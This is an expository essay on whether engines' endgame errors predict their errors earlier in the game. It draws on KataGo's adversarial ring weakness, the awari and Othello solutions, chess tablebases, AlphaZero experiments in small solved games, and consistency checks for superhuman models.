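The endgame error rates would not have helped predict KataGo's losses to the adversary. With 100 visits, KataGo chose wrongly between 0.3% and 26% of the time, depending on the set of positions, while the adversary won 97% of its games. Neither figure describes ordinary play, because the puzzles are deliberately difficult and the adversary steers every game towards a ring.

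The adversary mainly makes dangerous rings more common, and does less to change how often KataGo errs when one appears. Suppose one ordinary game in 100,000 (an invented number) contains a dangerous ring and KataGo loses 97% of those games. KataGo would then lose about one game in 100,000 to this weakness, which would explain how people could use it for years without exploiting the weakness.

Ranking networks by general strength can also fail to show which is harder to exploit. At 4,096 visits each, the 2022 network beat the version with nine rounds of extra training in 66% of their games. But adversaries trained against each network won 97% of games against the 2022 network and only 59% against the version with extra training. Nobody has reported endgame scores for that version. If endgame scores followed general strength, the 2022 network would score better despite being easier to exploit.

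KataGo makes almost opposite errors in the two settings. In the endgame puzzles it captures too readily and loses about a point, while against the adversary it fails to make a capture that would save a huge group. An analyst who predicted its middlegame play from its endgame errors would have expected it to capture the stones inside the ring.

One endgame finding also held in the middlegame, where a large search again often failed to correct the network's misjudgment. Someone who had seen KataGo miss a winning endgame move even with 200,000 visits would have had good reason to doubt that search could correct a serious error elsewhere.

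### Could the endgame tests have pointed to the circular groups?

Decomposition search requires provably safe stones, and a ring that the opponent can capture is not safe. The modified problems therefore don't test whether a large group will survive, which is what KataGo misjudges. The coverage condition fails, so a perfect score on every solved endgame would have shown nothing about how KataGo evaluates rings.

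Ladders, zigzag chases that can run across the whole board, offered a better clue. Players can check many of them even in the middlegame, because the moves are nearly forced. Researchers reported in 2019 that ELF OpenGo, another AlphaZero-style program, often mishandled ladders. Ju and colleagues treat ladders and rings as related problems, because both require a network to combine information from distant parts of the board.

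KataGo's designers gave its network an input that marks stones caught in ladders. This helps with ladders but not with rings of stones. It may also have hidden a sign of weakness, since a KataGo network that handles ladders well with this help could still be poor at connecting distant points on the board.

Exact solvers for life-and-death problems, which ask whether a player can save a particular group, are more relevant to this question. Shih and colleagues studied a solver that, when it proves that a group lives, also identifies the part of the board the proof depends on, so it can ignore the opponent's moves elsewhere. It solved 83 of 106 problems from a well-known book within five minutes each. For one of them, it found a second correct first move that the book did not list.

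The solver's own network, which is separate from KataGo, misjudged rare patterns. That finding would at least have been a reason to look at shapes that seldom occur in training, which plausibly include large rings, but someone would still have had to think of testing a ring. A small board might have been enough for the test, because the transformer version of KataGo misjudged circular groups even on 11-by-11 boards.

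### Worst case and typical play

A defender of endgame tests can reply that the comparison is unfair, because an audit estimates how often an engine errs on a sample of positions, while an adversary uses months of computing to find the positions where the engine errs most. Nobody should expect an average error rate to predict the worst case, so the adversary's 97% win rate doesn't contradict a low error rate in ordinary play.

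This is right for error rates. If an engine makes no errors in 345 independent and fairly chosen positions, its error rate on such positions is probably below about 0.9%. But the engine could still get every position of a rare type wrong. If that type makes up one in 100,000 positions, it adds only 0.001% to the error rate. An auditor sampling at random would need to check a huge number of positions to find it, while an adversary can learn to create it.

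The distinction matters less to someone who has to rely on the engine. If an opponent can influence which positions arise, the typical error rate is the wrong number to use. The opponent doesn't need special skill, because people have learned the attack from game records. The original adversary won 2.5% of its games against the transformer version at 512 visits, without having trained against that version.

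The endgame puzzles aren't a sample of typical play. Their composers, like the adversary, looked for positions that produce mistakes, but they looked only among endgames with safe stones and found a different weakness than the adversary did.

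## Engine judgments checked years later in awari, Othello and chess

The people who exposed KataGo's blind spot searched for positions where it fails. Researchers can get a fairer sample when someone solves a game, or a large part of one, after its best programs have competed. The programs' moves are on record, and nobody chose the games because they contained mistakes.

The timing also rules out contamination, because nobody can tune a program on answers that don't exist yet. Leela's developers, by contrast, can correct its training data using existing tablebases. An old engine version that still runs is as good as an old game record, provided that it came out before the solution and that researchers choose the positions without first looking at the engine's answers.

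### Two awari programs at the 2000 Computer Olympiad

Awari is a game of African origin, played with 48 stones on two rows of six pits. A player empties one of their own pits and drops the stones one by one into the pits that follow. If the last stone brings an opponent's pit to two or three stones, the player captures them. Whoever captures more than 24 wins. The board empties as the game goes on, so awari's endgames are positions with few stones.

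Romein and Bal (2002), in *Awari is Solved*, worked backwards from the end of the game through all 889 billion reachable positions, which took 144 processors 51 hours. They found that awari is a draw with perfect play. They then used this solution to check the eight games that two leading programs, Marvin and Softwari, had played against each other at the 2000 Computer Olympiad. People had expected both programs to play almost perfectly.

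Romein and Bal count a move as wrong if it leads to fewer captures than the best move. By that standard, the program Marvin chose a correct move 82% of the time and the program Softwari 87%. They estimate that the two would lose to the complete database by about 27 stones to 21.

A wrong move doesn't always change the result, because a player who is well ahead can afford to give up a stone. Romein and Bal printed the games with the exact score after every mistake, so the mistakes that changed the result can be counted separately:

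| | Marvin | Softwari |
|---|---|---|
| Moves played | 194 | 194 |
| Wrong moves | 34 | 26 |
| Wrong moves while still in the opening book | 12 | 7 |
| Outcome-changing errors | 15 | 15 |

Softwari gave up stones less often, but each program threw away a win or a draw on 15 moves, about 8% of its total. Marvin won the match 4.5 to 3.5, winning the deciding game despite making 13 wrong moves. The sample is too small to rank the programs, since 39 of the 60 wrong moves came in two of the eight games.

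Both programs had complete databases for positions with up to 34 stones, and the organisers stopped each game at about that point because the programs would have played the rest perfectly. An analyst who judged the programs by their endgames would therefore have found no errors and badly underestimated how much they erred on fuller boards.

The programs looked up their endgame moves in databases, so their perfect record in the endgame doesn't show how well they would have evaluated such positions themselves. The same applies to a chess engine that uses tablebases during a test.

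Being close to the databases didn't visibly help the programs either. Judging by the stones captured in the game records, they chose a wrong move about 15% of the time both with 42 or more stones on the board and with fewer. One might have expected fewer errors later in the game, since a search that starts near 34 stones should reach the databases more often.

Of the 60 wrong moves, 19 came from the programs' opening books, which hold moves stored before the game, so a shortage of time during play does not explain all the errors. Some of these 19 came as early as the third move. The books reflected players' mistaken beliefs about the openings. Three replies to the usual first move draw, but players had thought that only one avoided a loss. They had also believed that some losing openings were drawn.

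The commentary published in 2000 missed most of these errors because the commentators had no way to see them. It put question marks on six moves, five of which were mistakes, and overlooked the other 55 mistakes. It also described Softwari as at least two stones behind for the rest of the last game, when Softwari drew level three times.

A better awari experiment is now possible. *Awari game score database* (Romein, 2024) makes the whole solution available for download, in parts sorted by the number of stones. A researcher could switch off an awari program's endgame databases, count its errors in positions with up to 20 stones and use them to predict its errors in positions with more. The predictions could be checked at every stage up to the full board, which isn't possible in chess.

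### Edax and the Othello proof

In Othello, players take turns placing discs on an 8-by-8 board and flip any enemy discs they trap in a line. *Othello is Solved* (Takizawa, 2023) reports a computer proof that perfect play leads to a draw. The proof is a weak solution, which means it gives the value of the starting position and a way for either player to avoid losing from there, but leaves most other positions unsolved.

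Takizawa used Edax, one of the strongest Othello programs, to decide what to prove. After ten moves, when 50 squares are still empty, there are 2,958,551 possible positions, counting mirror images as one and leaving out positions without a legal move. Edax searched each for ten seconds, and longer if the score was close to a draw. Takizawa then chose 2,587 of these positions and formed a hypothesis about the value of each. Together the hypotheses implied that Othello is a draw with perfect play, and all of them turned out to be true.

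If those positions were a random sample, the perfect result would put Edax's error rate below about 0.12%. But Takizawa chose them using Edax's scores. When Edax scored a position as a win for the player to move, the proof needed only one winning move, and the algorithm took the one with the best score. The proof could skip many positions where Edax's scores were less certain, so nobody learned whether those scores were right.

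Edax did less well later in the game. To prove the 2,587 hypotheses, Takizawa had to solve about 1.5 billion positions with 36 empty squares, and estimated the value of each beforehand. The true values sometimes differed from the estimates, though Takizawa doesn't report how often. When they differed, the algorithm recorded the correct value and worked out which further positions it needed.

The errors appear on the fuller board, which should be easier to judge, probably because those positions were searched less. The estimates at 36 empty squares came from Edax's evaluation function with at most a two-move search, while the scores at 50 came from searches of ten seconds or more. Leela's raw policy and its full search differ in much the same way.

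Edax also took a surprisingly long time to solve some positions with 36 empty squares even though one side seemed far ahead. Takizawa suggests that the evaluation function may make large systematic errors, especially in positions that are unlikely to occur in real games. A proof has to refute bad moves as well as good ones, so it includes many such positions.

This is only a possible explanation. Takizawa also considered Edax's search poorly suited to solving lopsided positions and modified it for that reason, so a long search doesn't necessarily mean the estimate was wrong. The code and raw results are public, so someone could recompute the estimates, count how many were wrong, and see whether the errors cluster in positions that players reach only through bad moves. That would measure how distribution shift affects an engine.

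### Checkers

Checkers seems to offer the same opportunity, because people trusted its champion program, Chinook, long before anyone solved the game. *Checker is solved* describes Chinook as much stronger than all human players by 1996. Jonathan Schaeffer's team later proved that the game is a draw, and IEEE Spectrum's *checkers solved* explains that they used Chinook to judge which line of play looked strongest and examined that line first. The program's judgments therefore guided the proof, as in Othello, but nobody appears to have published a count of how many were right.

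The best-known reversal in checkers was of a human judgment. According to Discover's *the next jump in artificial intelligence*, players argued for a century over whether White could win a certain position, and in 1900 an article convinced them that White could. In 1997 Chinook found almost instantly that the position was a draw. The accepted analysis had a mistake on its third move.

Scientific American's *Computers Solve Checkers* reports that nobody was surprised when checkers proved to be a draw, because so many games between top players end that way. Experts had also expected draws in awari and Othello, and people were right about the starting position in all three games. The awari programs still chose the wrong move about 15% of the time, so correctly judging the starting position is weak evidence of accurate play.

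### Eight-piece chess tables in 2026

Chess is partway through the same process. In February 2026 Lichess announced its tables for eight-piece positions with opposed pawns, which had already been online for a while, labeled "experimental". They take up 63 tebibytes and cover about 500 trillion positions, slightly more than the complete seven-piece set. They leave out very unequal endings in which one side has only a king and a pawn. Lichess does not expect a complete eight-piece set in the near future.

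The main obstacle is storage. In *disk-based 8-piece TB generator* (May 2026), the programmer behind the seven-piece Syzygy tables, writing as syzygy, announced a program that can build any eight-piece table with at most one pawn on a powerful home computer. A complete set needs 2,520 tables and between 1.5 and 2 petabytes, more than twenty times the size of the opposed-pawn tables. Each of the largest tables would take two weeks to a month to build.

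By then the program had finished two tables, both of unlikely endings: six knights against a bare king, and four knights against two rooks. For the second ending, its counts of wins, draws and losses exactly matched those from Marc Bourzutschky's separate program. This is reassuring, because grading an engine against a table requires the table to be right.

### Chess verdicts that later proofs overturned

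Nobody appears to have compared a large set of earlier engine verdicts with the eight-piece tables. The published comparisons cover single positions, and some use judgments recorded before the answer was known.

Müller and Haworth (2019), in *FinalGen revisited*, used a program that builds a table for one particular position. It works only if neither side has more than one piece besides the king and pawns, but it can handle more than seven pieces. They applied it to games already played, with these results:

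- In a queen ending at the 2018 Chess Olympiad, Vidit Gujrathi pushed a pawn and turned a win into a draw. Stockfish was commenting on the game live and completely missed the change.
- In a computer tournament, Leela had a winning nine-piece position against the engine Ethereal on move 94. The game ended in a draw on move 175, so Leela made an outcome-changing error somewhere in between.
- In a 1989 game, people had long believed that a bishop held a fortress against a rook. The table confirmed an earlier analysis showing that White wins.

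The Leela game is the most useful of the three because it shows a real half-point loss that nobody could have confirmed with seven-piece tables at the time. But Müller and Haworth chose famous or puzzling games, so their cases can't give an error rate.

An engine can also choose the right move but score the position wrongly. ChessBase's *cooks and finds with 8 piece tablebases* (2022) describes an eight-piece position from a 1998 junior championship in which Black can force mate in 370 moves, starting with the only winning move, rook to a2. A strong engine with six-piece tablebases chose that move within a minute on a laptop but scored Black as only slightly better. ChessBase selected the position because the win was extremely long, and tested the engine after the answer was known. The engine's low score also isn't much of a fault in practice, since the 50-move rule could turn such a long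 win into a draw.

The new tables have already been used to regrade human play. *Tablebase revelations* (2026) searched an archive of Irish games and found 4,642 that contained a covered position, either in the game or in the notes. In one 1980 game, Anthony McCarthy was two pawns down against Louis Roos but could have drawn. He moved a rook to the wrong square, Roos missed the only winning reply, and McCarthy erred again on move 54 and lost. A researcher could do the same with archives of computer games, although the engines in them may have used seven-piece tablebases.

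### Predicting eight-piece errors from seven-piece errors

The small test suggested earlier, which uses seven-piece positions with opposed pawns to predict errors with eight pieces, could cover rankings and locations as well as rates. A researcher would make the predictions before looking at any eight-piece results:

1. Choose several engine versions from before the eight-piece tables came online, fix their search budgets and switch off their tablebases.
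2. Collect seven-piece positions with opposed pawns from real games, taking one position per game. Leave out lost positions, positions where every move has the same result, and the unequal endings that the new tables omit.
3. Measure each engine's error rate for each type of position, such as rook endings with one opposed pair of pawns.
4. Publish the predictions for eight pieces: how often each engine will err, which will err least, and which types will cause the most errors.
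5. Collect eight-piece positions in the same way and grade the engines' moves.

Both sets of positions need the same definition of a win. The seven-piece Syzygy tables mark wins that the 50-move rule would turn into draws, while the new tables store the distance to the next capture, promotion or mate without applying that rule. The simplest solution is to disregard the rule in both sets. Otherwise the same kind of position could count as won with eight pieces and drawn with seven, and the engines would appear to make more errors only because the rules changed.

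Taking positions from games matters because pieces in games usually defend each other. In *Tablebase suggestion*, the Syzygy author points out that with more pieces on a random board, the best move is more often a capture that simply wins material. The post also suggests that most eight-piece positions from games are still easy, because they are either too balanced to lose or too one-sided to spoil. Many of the Irish positions were trivial too, including 1,643 that led straight to a simpler ending or came after the game's last move.

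The test therefore needs a large sample. If an engine erred in a hypothetical 0.2% of seven-piece positions and 0.3% of eight-piece ones, it would take about 45,000 positions of each kind for the difference to reach three standard errors. Rarer types of position would need separate samples. Lichess users reach so many eight-piece endings that enough positions should be easy to find, and running the engines on them would take far less computing than building the tables did.

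The predictions also need baselines for comparison. One forecast could assume that each type keeps its seven-piece error rate, and another that errors multiply as they did between four and five pieces in the Alberta tests. A useful method has to rank clearly more than half the pairs of engines correctly, since a coin toss would get half right. It should also beat a simple forecast based on playing strength, or the endgame errors would add nothing.

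Bourzutschky has also solved some nine-piece endings, those with two opposed pairs of pawns and no other pawns. Researchers could extend the same forecasts to these endings and measure how much accuracy falls with each added piece. The seven-piece positions used for comparison should then also have two opposed pairs, because if the pawn structure changed along with the number of pieces, researchers couldn't tell which had caused the errors.

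## AlphaZero-style players in games that can be checked from the first move

Chess tablebases cover only the end of the game. In Connect Four and a few other small games, a solver can grade every move, so researchers can compare a player's early errors with its late ones. Several groups have trained small AlphaZero-style programs and graded them this way.

Connect Four is the game they use most. Players take turns dropping discs into an upright grid of seven columns and six rows, and the first to line up four discs wins. With perfect play the first player wins, but only by starting in the middle column. A solver written by Pascal Pons searches to the end of the game to find the exact result of any position and how many moves the win or loss takes.

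### Zipf's law for positions

Neumann and Gros (2024), in *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law*, trained networks of many sizes on Connect Four, checkers, Oware (another name for awari) and Pentago, a five-in-a-row game. The networks were simple ones with three hidden layers, and each player searched 300 steps per move. Neumann and Gros counted how often each position came up in the players' games.

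The counts followed Zipf's law, a pattern best known from word counts. If someone ranks the positions from most to least common, the frequency of the position at rank n is roughly proportional to

1 / n^α

where α was between about 0.75 and 1.05, depending on the game. When α is 1, the 100th most common position occurs a hundredth as often as the most common one.

The pattern comes from the way games branch. In an invented game, players choose at random from seven legal moves every turn, and no two sequences of moves lead to the same position. Each of the 7 positions after one move occurs in 1/7 of games, and each of the 49 positions after two moves occurs in 1/49. Those 49 positions rank 8th to 56th in frequency, so their frequency is roughly 1 divided by their rank. The same holds for every later turn. Real games have less regular rules, which smooth the steps into a curve. Human players'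 chess openings follow the same pattern, so it isn't specific to AlphaZero.

The mix of positions also affects how much a bigger network helps. Neumann and Gros varied how randomly their trained Connect Four players chose moves. Over part of the range, reducing the randomness left the chance of a correct move the same, but it made the players repeat popular games more often and changed how fast playing strength grew with network size. Since the quality of the moves hadn't changed, they attribute the change in growth to the different mix of positions.

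### Value errors on rare positions

Neumann and Gros borrowed a theory, first proposed for language models, that a network can learn only a limited amount and learns the most common things first. If the theory applies to board games, value estimates should be most accurate for the most common positions.

A test in Connect Four used true values from Pons's solver. A network's error on a position was (z − v)², where z is the true result (1 for a win, 0 for a draw, −1 for a loss) and v is the network's estimate. The error tended to rise gradually as positions became rarer, probably because networks don't learn similar positions independently. Larger networks had lower errors.

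The rarer positions should have been easier, because they come later in the game and the time the solver needs falls exponentially with rank. The network's value estimates were therefore worst on the positions that a conventional program solves fastest.

Grupen, Hanlon and colleagues (2023), in *Policy-Value Alignment and Robustness in Search-based Multi-Agent Learning*, found the same link between errors and training frequency in tic-tac-toe, where every legal position can be checked. Their AlphaZero program played perfectly when it searched, but its value estimates were often wrong, mostly for positions it had rarely or never visited in training. The network predicted a loss with near certainty in some positions that it could win.

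Search makes the network's value errors less likely to affect the player's moves, especially near the end of a game, where it can follow every line to the finish. The raw network's value errors can therefore grow as the end approaches while the full player's move errors shrink.

*Game Solving with Online Fine-Tuning* (2023) describes a solver for a variant of Go on a 7-by-7 board. The solver uses a network to decide which moves to examine. Like the Othello proof, its proofs include many positions that rarely arise in good play, so the network saw few like them in training. Retraining the network on positions from a proof while the proof was still running cut the number of positions searched to 22% of what it was without retraining.

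### Larger networks that got worse at openings

In Connect Four and Pentago, players fill an empty board, so the most common positions come early. In Oware and checkers, players gradually remove pieces. The number of possible positions grows and then shrinks, so many games pass through the same few endings, and some late positions are as common as openings. When only two kings are left in checkers, for example, there are 992 possible arrangements.

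In Neumann and Gros's Oware data, the 100 most common positions are all openings, while late positions make up more than 80% of those from rank 164 on. At that rank, the value error of all but the largest networks jumped by up to a factor of ten.

Playing strength in both games rose with network size up to a point and then fell, a pattern researchers call inverse scaling. To see why, Neumann and Gros separated early Oware positions from late ones. Larger networks had lower errors on late positions, but smaller networks did better on early ones. Neumann and Gros plot these errors as curves and don't list the values.

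The same thing happened within a single network as it trained. The largest Oware network's error on late positions kept falling, while its error on early positions fell, levelled off and then rose.

Neumann and Gros suggest this explanation:

1. A small network has room for roughly the 100 to 200 most common positions, which are nearly all openings. A large one has room for many more, and most of those are late positions.
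2. As the players improve, the results of games from opening positions change. The results from late positions hardly change, because those games are already decided.
3. The small network is now wrong about most of what it has learned, so training corrects it. The large network is still right about most positions, so it can get stuck with wrong estimates for a small number of openings.

They present this as a hypothesis, and it is complicated by their finding that removing all the late positions from training didn't fix the problem. They suspect that late positions only partly overlap with what the large networks learn too much of.

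This is close to the worst case for anyone who can check only the end of a game. If they chose between Oware networks by late-game accuracy, they could pick a larger one that plays openings worse and is weaker overall. A network's endgame scores could also improve during training while its opening play got worse. Late-game accuracy can therefore rank two networks wrongly even when they have the same design.

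Neumann and Gros didn't use true values for Oware, though. They compared each estimate with the result of the player's own game. Near the end of a game, that result should nearly always match the position's true value, but in an opening it may not. Suppose an opening position is a draw with perfect play, but the player's own games from it split evenly between wins and losses. An estimate of 0 is exactly right, yet its squared error is 1 in every game. A larger network could therefore have a higher error early in the game simply because its games were less predictable.

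The fall in playing strength makes that reading less likely. Endings in Oware have few legal moves, so search can usually find the right one, and errors in the opening more plausibly explain the losses. Romein's awari database could settle this if someone trained the networks under the same rules as the database. Neumann and Gros didn't separate early errors from late ones in checkers, because late positions become dominant more gradually there and the test would need far more games.

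### First mistakes in Connect Four and Chomp

In *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games*, Kong, Ram and Yu (2026) trained AlphaZero players from three random starting points, had them play 60 games against themselves, and compared every move with Pons's solver. They also tested positions reached by random moves.

In a second version, the network also learned from the solver's best moves in its training games (auxiliary training), but it couldn't consult the solver when it played.

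Kong and colleagues repeated all this with Chomp, which starts with a rectangle of squares. On each turn, a player picks a square and removes it along with everything below it and to its right. Whoever has to take the top left square loses. In a lost Chomp position every move loses, so they graded only moves from winning positions.

| Game and training | Games with no mistake | Moves that match the solver | Average move of first mistake | Sampled positions matched |
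|---|---|---|---|---|
| Connect Four, standard | 0 of 60 | 78.5% | 1.9 | 33 of 56 |
| Connect Four, auxiliary | 0 of 60 | 84.9% | 6.3 | 43 of 56 |
| Chomp 9×10, standard | 0 of 60 | 60.9% | 1 | 17 of 34 |
| Chomp 9×10, auxiliary | 34 of 60 | 94.8% | 12.9 | 34 of 34 |
| Chomp 10×11, standard | 0 of 60 | 47.4% | 1 | 14 of 35 |
| Chomp 10×11, auxiliary | 60 of 60 | 100% | none | 29 of 35 |

The move numbers in the table start from one and include both players' moves. The standard Connect Four player usually made its first mistake on its first or second move. Auxiliary training delayed the first mistake by more than four moves on average, but the longest run of correct moves stayed at about 17.

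These figures overstate the outcome-changing errors in Connect Four because they also count slower wins and faster losses as mistakes. Kong and colleagues print one game by the standard player with the solver's score for each move. Five of the eight mistakes in that 39-move game changed the outcome, on moves 1, 10, 11, 14 and 22. The other three only made a loss faster or a win slower.

The player made no mistakes in the last 17 moves, but in five of those positions no mistake was possible, because only one column was open or all the open columns were equally good. To someone who could check only those 17 moves, the player's endgame would look perfect.

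The printed game by the player with auxiliary training has only three mistakes, on moves 19, 26 and 29 of 42, and all three changed the outcome. The standard player made eight mistakes in its game, all by move 22. Judging the players only by their moves after that point would have wrongly ranked the standard player higher. Two games are far too few to establish a pattern, and the players faced different positions.

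Chomp shows the contrast between early and late play more clearly. The standard player's first move was wrong in all 60 games on each of the two rectangular boards. Kong and colleagues observe that its play became consistently correct only once most of the board was gone. In the printed game on the 10×11 board, it got the first three moves wrong and then played ten winning positions in a row correctly. The 60 games on each board come from only three trained players, so they are not fully independent.

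Results on one board also failed to predict results on the next size up. The standard player made no mistakes in the printed games on 9×9 and 10×10 boards, but accuracy on the 10×11 board was 47%. Square boards have a simple winning method. The first player takes the square diagonally next to the poisoned corner, which leaves two arms of equal length, and then copies the opponent's moves on the other arm. With one more column, the arms are unequal and the method no longer works.

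Early errors may arise partly because a player learns from the results of its own imperfect games. In the graded Connect Four games, the player to move won from 117 of the 814 positions that the solver showed to be lost for that player. If training games go the same way, the network learns to treat such positions as wins. This should happen more often early in the game, when the opponent still has many moves in which to make a mistake.

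### Nim and the difference between a champion and an expert

With auxiliary training, the 10×11 Chomp player played 60 perfect games but still chose the wrong move in 6 of 35 sampled positions. *Impartial Games* (Zhou and Riis, 2022) describes this difference as one between a champion and an expert. A champion gets the best possible result from the normal starting position, often by steering towards positions it handles well, while an expert finds the right move in any position that can legally arise. Endgame tests that draw from every legal position measure whether a player is an expert, whereas ordinary games come closer to measuring whether it is a champion.

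Zhou and Riis trained AlphaZero-style players on Nim, a game in which two players take turns removing any number of counters from one heap, and whoever takes the last counter wins. A short calculation gives the right move. When the heap sizes are written in binary, one above another, the player to move is in a losing position if every column has an even number of ones. With heaps of 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9, the columns for 1 and 8 have odd counts. Taking the whole heap of 9 makes every count even, so it wins.

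The rule for working out who is winning is easy for a person to learn but hard for a neural network, because removing a single counter can change the winner. Seeing all but one of the heaps tells a player nothing about who is winning, whereas seeing most of a chess board usually gives some idea.

The value network classified about 90% of positions correctly with five heaps, a little over 60% with six and about 50% with seven, which is no better than chance. With seven heaps, the policy was close to random too. Zhou and Riis used a separate network for each board and didn't sort the positions by stage of play. They note that search can still handle positions near the end, where it can examine all the remaining play. A player could therefore finish seven-heap games perfectly even if its network did no better than chance at the start.

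### Calculating the correlation between late and early errors

Nobody appears to have calculated whether players that make fewer errors late in a game also make fewer early on. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Approximate Value Iteration in Self-Play* (Boige, Boumaza and Scherrer, 2026) came closest. It compared AlphaZero with approximate value iteration, a simpler training method that adjusts the network's estimate for each position to match the best result its estimates predict one move ahead. The method uses no tree search in training, and the players it trained looked only one move ahead in most of the tests.

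Boige and colleagues trained 20 Connect Four players this way and 25 with AlphaZero, five at each of five search budgets. They used Pons's solver to test them on 1,500 positions from random play and 1,500 from nearly perfect play. They divided the positions into openings, middlegames and endgames by the number of discs on the board.

At every stage of the game, the players trained by value iteration were more accurate than those trained by AlphaZero, or about as accurate. This supports endgame tests, because comparing the two methods on late positions would have shown roughly how they compare in the openings. But this evidence is about the average accuracy of each method, not about individual players.

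Lower value errors didn't guarantee better results in games either. In direct Connect Four matches, AlphaZero with the largest search budget was ahead by 0.09 points a game, with a win worth 1 and a loss −1.

Boige and colleagues have published their code, so someone could do the missing calculation:

1. Train at least 25 players with the same method, the same search budget and the same amount of training, varying only the random seed.
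2. Collect 10,000 early positions with up to 14 discs and 10,000 late ones with 28 or more. Leave out lost positions and those where every move has the same result.
3. Give every player the same positions and count its outcome-changing errors, once using the raw network and once with search.
4. Compare the players' order on late positions with their order on early ones.

A suitable measure for the last step is Kendall's τ:

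τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

Twenty-five players form 300 pairs. If 225 pairs have the same order at both stages and 75 have opposite orders, τ is 0.5. A value of 1 would mean late errors rank the players perfectly, and a negative value would mean they tend to reverse the order. With 25 players, τ would have to be above about 0.28 to be clearly distinguishable from chance.

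The players need equal training because training usually reduces both kinds of error. If the group mixed barely trained and fully trained players, τ would be high even if late errors couldn't distinguish between two fully trained players. The existing sets of positions are also too small. If their six groups are the same size, each set has about 250 late positions, and a player that errs in 2% of them makes about five errors. The solver takes less than a tenth of a second for most positions, so grading the larger sets would take a few hours.

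Running the same calculation in Oware, using the awari database for the correct answers, would test the case where Neumann and Gros's results suggest a negative τ. It would make sense to include networks of different sizes, because larger networks seem to play better late in the game but worse in the opening.

### Objections about size

These games and networks are tiny compared with chess and Leela. That objection is strongest against the Connect Four results of Kong and colleagues, whose players trained on only 14,000 games. Neumann and Gros report that their largest Connect Four networks came close to perfect play. A player that doesn't reliably open in the middle column is undertrained, so its early errors don't show a limit of AlphaZero's method. Kong and colleagues' tables also list only agreement with the solver, not results against people or other programs.

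Inverse scaling may not carry over to chess either. Neumann and Gros point out that checkmate can come while the board is still fairly full, so chess games don't converge on a small set of final positions the way Oware and checkers games do. That removes the main reason to expect networks to learn common late positions at the expense of openings. The problem also depended on the training settings, since Oware players trained with different ones reached higher ratings.

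The effect of frequency appears in chess. Leela's raw policy erred most at decision depths that are rare in an ending, which fits the idea that networks learn common positions first. In another experiment that Neumann and Gros describe, Ruoss and colleagues trained chess networks on positions from human games. The networks solved puzzles better when every position had equal weight in training than when common positions had more.

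Zhou and Riis also found a trace of the Nim problem in a large Leela network. They built a pawn ending in which the right move follows from the rules of a Nim-like game. The raw policy gave 50.4% to a losing pawn move and 20.7% to the winning one, and the search corrected this after a few positions. That ending was easy to search, so the result is weak evidence about whether search would correct a similar mistake in a middlegame.

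The small games show that a player can be accurate near the end and wrong on its first move, so good endgame results can't guarantee good play earlier. They don't show how often this happens or how large the difference is in chess. More training and search would probably reduce Leela's errors at both stages, but part of the Oware explanation also applies to its training, because late positions have more reliable results to learn from than early ones. Tablebase rescoring increases this difference in reliability.

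## Showing that an engine errs in a middlegame without knowing the right move

No solver can grade every move of most chess middlegames, as one can for a Connect Four game. Anyone who predicts middlegame errors from endgame errors therefore needs another way to show that the predicted errors exist. Several partial methods exist, and most can show that an engine erred somewhere in a group of games or scores, but not where.

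### Games with contradictory results

Suppose an engine plays itself 100 times from one middlegame position, and the games end in 70 draws, 25 wins for White and 5 wins for Black. At least 30 of those games contain an outcome-changing error, whatever the position's true value.

The proof needs only the definition of game-theoretic value. Because that value assumes perfect play, only an error can change it. If a game's result differs from the value of its first position, at least one move in the game was an error. There are three possibilities:

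| True value of the position | Games that must contain an error | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Draw | All wins by either side | 30 |
| Win for White | Draws and Black wins | 75 |
| Win for Black | Draws and White wins | 95 |

The lowest of the three numbers is 30. For N games from one position, the general rule is

games with an error ≥ N − max(White wins, draws, Black wins)

The moves have to decide each game. A loss on time proves nothing about them, and neither does the result of a game that the organisers stopped early because the engines' scores agreed.

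The true number of games with errors can be much higher than the bound, because two errors in one game can cancel out and an engine that always makes the same error produces no contradiction. If Dvoretsky is right that the programs of 2012 threw away a win by taking Hazai's queen, 100 games from that position might well have all ended in draws. The bound would then have been zero, even though every game contained an error.

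*Fairer Chess* (2021) reports that 98% of AlphaZero's games against itself at one minute per move were draws, so at least 2% contain an error. Some of these errors may come from deliberate variety. *Assessing Game Balance with AlphaZero* (Tomašev, Paquet and colleagues, 2020) explains that the program varied the first 20 half-moves at random, favouring the moves it had searched most.

Stockfish's test games give a higher one. Fishtest plays each opening twice, with the two versions swapping colours. If the versions score one point each, the two games had the same result: both were draws, or the same colour won both. Any other score means that the results contradict each other and at least one game contains an error. Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20260824-1629* (2026) gives the counts for one small change to the program:

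| Time limit | Pairs of games | Contradictory pairs | Games with an error, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 20,752 | 9,556 | 23% |
| Long | 55,617 | 23,553 | 21% |

About half of these games had a winner, so the openings were clearly lopsided. The figures don't apply to games from balanced openings, which top engines nearly always draw. Playing only two games per opening also gives a weak bound. If an engine's results from every opening followed the 70, 25 and 5 split above, pairs of games would show errors in only about 22% of games on average, while long series would show them in 30%.

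The bound is also a poor way to rank engines. *Opening Rankings from Engine Self-Play Are Less Certain Than They Look* (2026) had Stockfish play itself at three reduced strength settings. These are the bounds implied by its draw rates and its estimates of White's average score:

| Strength setting | Draws | Games with an error, at least | Games with an error if chess is a draw, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
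| 1320 | 1.1% | 47% | 99% |
| 2000 | 12.8% | 53% | 87% |
| 2500 | 16.2% | 56% | 84% |

The general bound rises with strength, although a stronger player presumably makes fewer errors. At the weakest setting White won slightly more than half the games, and the bound must hold even if all those wins were the correct result. If the starting position is a draw, as most experts believe, the bound falls with strength instead. The draw rates are uncertain because a second experiment in the same work, on different hardware, didn't reproduce them.

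The errors could also have occurred in the endgame. A researcher can rule that out by replacing each game's result with the tablebase value of the first position with seven pieces. Any remaining contradiction must come from an error made with eight or more pieces on the board.

### Four consistency checks

A second method compares an engine's scores instead of its results. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, looked for positions whose values must be equal and asked whether the engine scored them equally. They used four checks:

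- Forced move: if a player has only one legal move, the position has the same value before and after it.
- Recommended move: the value shouldn't change when the player makes the move that the engine considers best.
- Mirroring: if White and Black exchange positions and turns, the player to move has the same prospects as before.
- Rotation and reflection: without pawns or castling, the board has no fixed direction, so turning or flipping it changes nothing.

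For the first three checks, they took 400,000 middlegame positions from games between strong players, all after move 15 and with at least ten pieces. Pawnless middlegames are rare, so for the last check they generated 200,000 random positions in which each side had a king and the same three other pieces. Those positions have eight pieces, one more than the complete tablebases cover.

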